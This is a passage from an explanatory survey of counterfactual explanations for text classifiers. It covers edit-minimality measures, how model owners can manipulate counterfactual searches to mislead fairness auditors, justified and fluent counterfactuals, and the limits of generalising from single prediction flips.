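| Polyjuice | 87% | 6.21 | 77% | 0.99 |
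| TextFooler | 62% | 0.01 | 79% | 0.04 |

The clearest result is for MiCE on IMDB, where every first edit flipped the prediction and there are only two classes. MiCE therefore missed smaller flips for at least some of these reviews. The Newsgroups figure is harder to interpret. If the first edit failed, or if MiCE aimed for a third class on the way back, then text A was not a valid answer, and a longer edit does not show that MiCE missed a smaller flip.

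The IMDB figure probably understates the problem. MiCE leaves much of the original wording in place, and Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that these remnants make it easy to return the text to its original class. When they ran another round, in which MiCE had to edit the text out of that class again, the average inconsistency over the two rounds rose to 5.95 words.

An inconsistency of zero doesn't prove that the edits are minimal. A method that replaced every word each time would also score about zero, because its second edit would be as large as its first. TextFooler scores well partly because it swaps single words for close neighbours, which are easy to swap back.

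A failed search also doesn't prove that a prediction is robust. TextFooler found no flip for 38% of the IMDB reviews, but MiCE flipped all of them on the same classifier. At most, TextFooler's failures are evidence that the classifier resists close synonyms. Proving that a prediction is robust would require checking every text within the chosen distance, or a mathematical proof that covers them all.

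### Models that hide smaller changes

The owner of a model can exploit the gap between the smallest change that flips its output and the change that a search finds. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) imagine an auditor who checks whether two groups of people need equally large changes to get a good outcome. They train neural networks that pass this audit but secretly let one group get the good outcome with much smaller changes.

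The result of a gradient search depends on where it starts, because the search moves towards a nearby solution, which can be far from the best one. Slack and colleagues exploit this by training the network together with a small fixed shift to the input, such as adding half a year to an applicant's age. A search from the real input ends at a distant solution, while a search from the shifted input ends at a close one. The training also keeps the network accurate and makes the unshifted results look equal for both groups.

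They tested this on data about violent crime in US communities, where the protected group was communities with a Black majority. The method of Wachter and colleagues found changes that averaged 35.68 in size for the protected group and 35.31 for the others. After the shift, the average for the others fell to 1.76, about 20 times smaller. The manipulated network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. With three other search methods on the same data, the shift made the changes 2.3 to 4.5 times smaller. On German credit data, it roughly halved them for all four methods.

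Every counterfactual the auditor saw really changed the prediction, but the auditor treated the size of the edits the search found as the distance to the decision boundary. Of the defences that changed the search's starting point, randomly perturbing the input worked best. It cut the reduction from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Using fewer features or a smaller network also helped, although the smaller network was less accurate.

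Slack and colleagues used tables of numbers, where a value can shift by a tiny amount. The same attack may not work on text, because words can't change that gradually. However, the sentiment classifier with manipulated gradients led HotFlip to replace stop words first, which is evidence that a model can also mislead a search over words. An auditor can run several searches and keep the smallest edit that flips the prediction, but Slack and colleagues leave open whether a model trained to mislead one search would also mislead another.

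### Different edits that flip the same prediction

On the 76 film reviews where human edits flipped the classifier's prediction, MiCE also flipped it every time. Its edits were similar in size to the human ones, averaging 0.179 compared with 0.149, but it changed only 29.8% of the words that people had changed.

Random edits would have changed at most about 18% of those words, since MiCE's edits amounted to 17.9% of the text. The overlap is therefore higher than chance, but most reviews must have had at least two rather different edits that worked.

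The disagreement doesn't mean that MiCE made a mistake. As Ross and colleagues point out, the human editors were trying to change the true label, while MiCE has to change the classifier's prediction. If a classifier relies on star ratings, an edit to the rating explains its prediction better than a rewrite of the plot summary. In each of the 76 cases, both edits changed the classifier's prediction, so both show something true about it.

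Several explanations can be equally good. Freiesleben calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Some researchers propose showing people several counterfactuals, which raises the question of how many and which ones. Others propose choosing one by its relevance or simplicity. Freiesleben considers the problem unsolved.

The choice of explanation matters most when the person receiving it did not run the search. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power. A bank with several true explanations could give the one least likely to lead to a complaint. Always giving the closest one would not fully solve this, because someone still has to decide how to compare £1,000 of income with a year of age. The paper questions the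 common assumption that the distribution of the training data is enough to settle that comparison.

Several edits are more useful to a developer than one. If changing the opening sentence flips a prediction and so does changing only the ending, neither edit was strictly necessary to flip it. Freezing the words changed in the first edit and searching again is a simple way to look for a second.

### Unrealistic text

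A classifier gives a prediction for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* that such an input makes a poor counterfactual explanation. For example, a counterfactual patient whose diagnosis had no basis in real medical cases would be useless to a doctor and might even be dangerous.

They call a counterfactual *justified* if small steps connect it to a correctly classified training example a without the prediction changing on the way:

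$$e_0 = x', \quad e_N = a, \quad d(e_i, e_{i+1}) < \varepsilon, \quad f(e_i) = f(x') \text{ for every } i$$

An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no correctly classified training example. To find these regions, Laugel and colleagues sampled random points around each input, grouped those with the opposite prediction into connected clusters, and checked whether each cluster led to such an example. On four small datasets, 29% to 81% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The worst case was a dataset on criminal reoffending, where on average 26.6% of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

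Actual search methods did better than one might expect from these figures. For the inputs at highest risk, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, three existing methods returned justified ones 63% to 100% of the time. The type of classifier also matters; logistic regression, for example, cannot have isolated pockets because its decision boundary is a single flat surface.

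Laugel and colleagues left high-dimensional data to future work, and it is unclear how well their test would suit text. The small steps could be one-word edits, but most of those produce nonsense. A chain of nonsense texts would probably connect almost any edited review to some training review, so the test would exclude very little. They also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples satisfy their definition, so a justified counterfactual can still have the wrong prediction.

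Methods for text usually require fluency instead. *LIME-LLM* applies this requirement when scoring how important each word is. The older method, LIME, deletes random words and records how the prediction changes. *LIME-LLM* has a language model fill the gaps and leaves every other word unchanged. It uses 20 versions of each text, half written to keep the predicted class and half to change it.

The researchers compared the scores with the words that human annotators had marked as important in 50 film-review sentences. *LIME-LLM* had an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.510 for LIME and 0.665 for Integrated Gradients, which needs white-box access. Integrated Gradients did better on a second measure, which puts more weight on picking out exactly the marked words, with 0.483 against 0.425 for *LIME-LLM*. The paper's explanation is that keeping a text fluent often means changing a whole phrase, which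 spreads the importance over several words.

These scores measure agreement with people on sentences that the classifier labelled correctly, so they cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier. If a classifier relied on a shortcut, an explanation that identified the shortcut would score worse than one that marked the words a person would choose.

Fluency rules can also hide inputs that a developer needs to see. When *LIME-LLM* asks for a version that changes the class, it forbids synonyms of the important words, because language models tended to replace "terrible" with "poor" rather than "great". This rule excludes edits like the change from "good" to "decent" that flipped RoBERTa's prediction in Pope and Fern's example. In the *LIME-LLM* study, LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases the whole text, produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxic posts, probably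 because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

Grammar checking is an extreme case. A classifier that labels sentences acceptable or unacceptable should switch its label to "unacceptable" only when an edit makes the sentence ungrammatical. A strict fluency rule would therefore reject every correct counterfactual that changes the label from "acceptable" to "unacceptable".

The opposite approach, accepting any flip, allows counterfactuals like CLOSS's "thisecrated movie", which reveals little about how BERT reads ordinary reviews. But Browne and Swift argue that researchers must expect people to plant unnatural inputs on purpose, and someone who wants to evade a toxicity filter has good reason to write strange text.

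A developer can therefore run the search with and without the fluency rule and keep the two sets of results separate. To investigate an odd flip, the developer can put other meaningless strings in the same place. If 18 out of 20 such strings also flip the prediction, the classifier is probably reacting to broken text in general or to the loss of the original word. If only "thisecrated" flips it, the classifier is reacting to something about that string.

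### From one flip to a rule

Many different rules can produce the same flip. Suppose changing "7/10" to "4/10" turns a positive prediction negative. The table gives three rules that would explain this, and what each predicts for other edits to the original review.

| Possible rule | "7/10" to "4/10" | "7/10" to "3/10" | Delete the rating | Add "with 4 friends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rating of 4 or less makes a review negative | flips | flips | no flip | no flip |
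| The number 4 makes a review negative | flips | no flip | no flip | flips |
| Only "7/10" kept this review positive | flips | flips | flips | no flip |

The first edit fits all three rules, and the other three edits distinguish between them. The result still applies to only one review, because the third rule is only about that review and the first two could fail in a review with stronger language.

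*The Hidden Assumptions* lists further conditions that people easily overlook when they generalise from a counterfactual. One is that the model is monotonic, meaning that more of a helpful change never hurts. Neural networks don't guarantee this, so an applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough can't safely assume that £60,000 would be too. Another is that the model has only two outcomes. With six news topics, an edit that explains why a post was labelled sport rather than religion may not explain why it wasn't labelled politics.

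A counterfactual may also no longer hold after the model is retrained, so developers have to check old counterfactuals again. Even two classifiers for the same task, such as BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, can respond very differently to the same edits.

Testing many edits can establish a general rule about a classifier's behaviour, but not how the network computes it. One network might compare the rating with a threshold, while another stores a separate response for each of the ten possible ratings. If the two networks give the same output for every text, they have the same counterfactuals. White-box access doesn't change this, because the gradients only guide the search, and the counterfactual consists of two texts and two predictions. Researchers have to examine or alter the network's internal vectors to find out how it reaches its output.

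### From the model to the world

Freiesleben distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the process it models. In another of his loan examples, the applicant learns that she would have received the loan with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. This is true of the model, but earning more and paying off a loan may take her five years, and by then the bank may reject her because of her age or because it uses a different algorithm.

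The edit changed two numbers and held everything else fixed, which the loan applicant cannot do in real life. *The Hidden Assumptions* similarly points out that advice based on counterfactuals assumes that a change in the data corresponds to a clear action, and that the features matter only for the decision at hand. For example, a second job might raise her income enough for the loan but leave her no time to care for her children.

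The words in a text are easy to change without changing anything they describe. Suppose a classifier that sorts job applications switches from "reject" to "interview" when "led a team of six" replaces "worked in a team of six". The flip proves that the classifier responds to the wording, which an applicant could use without ever having led a team. It is not evidence that people who have led teams do the job better.
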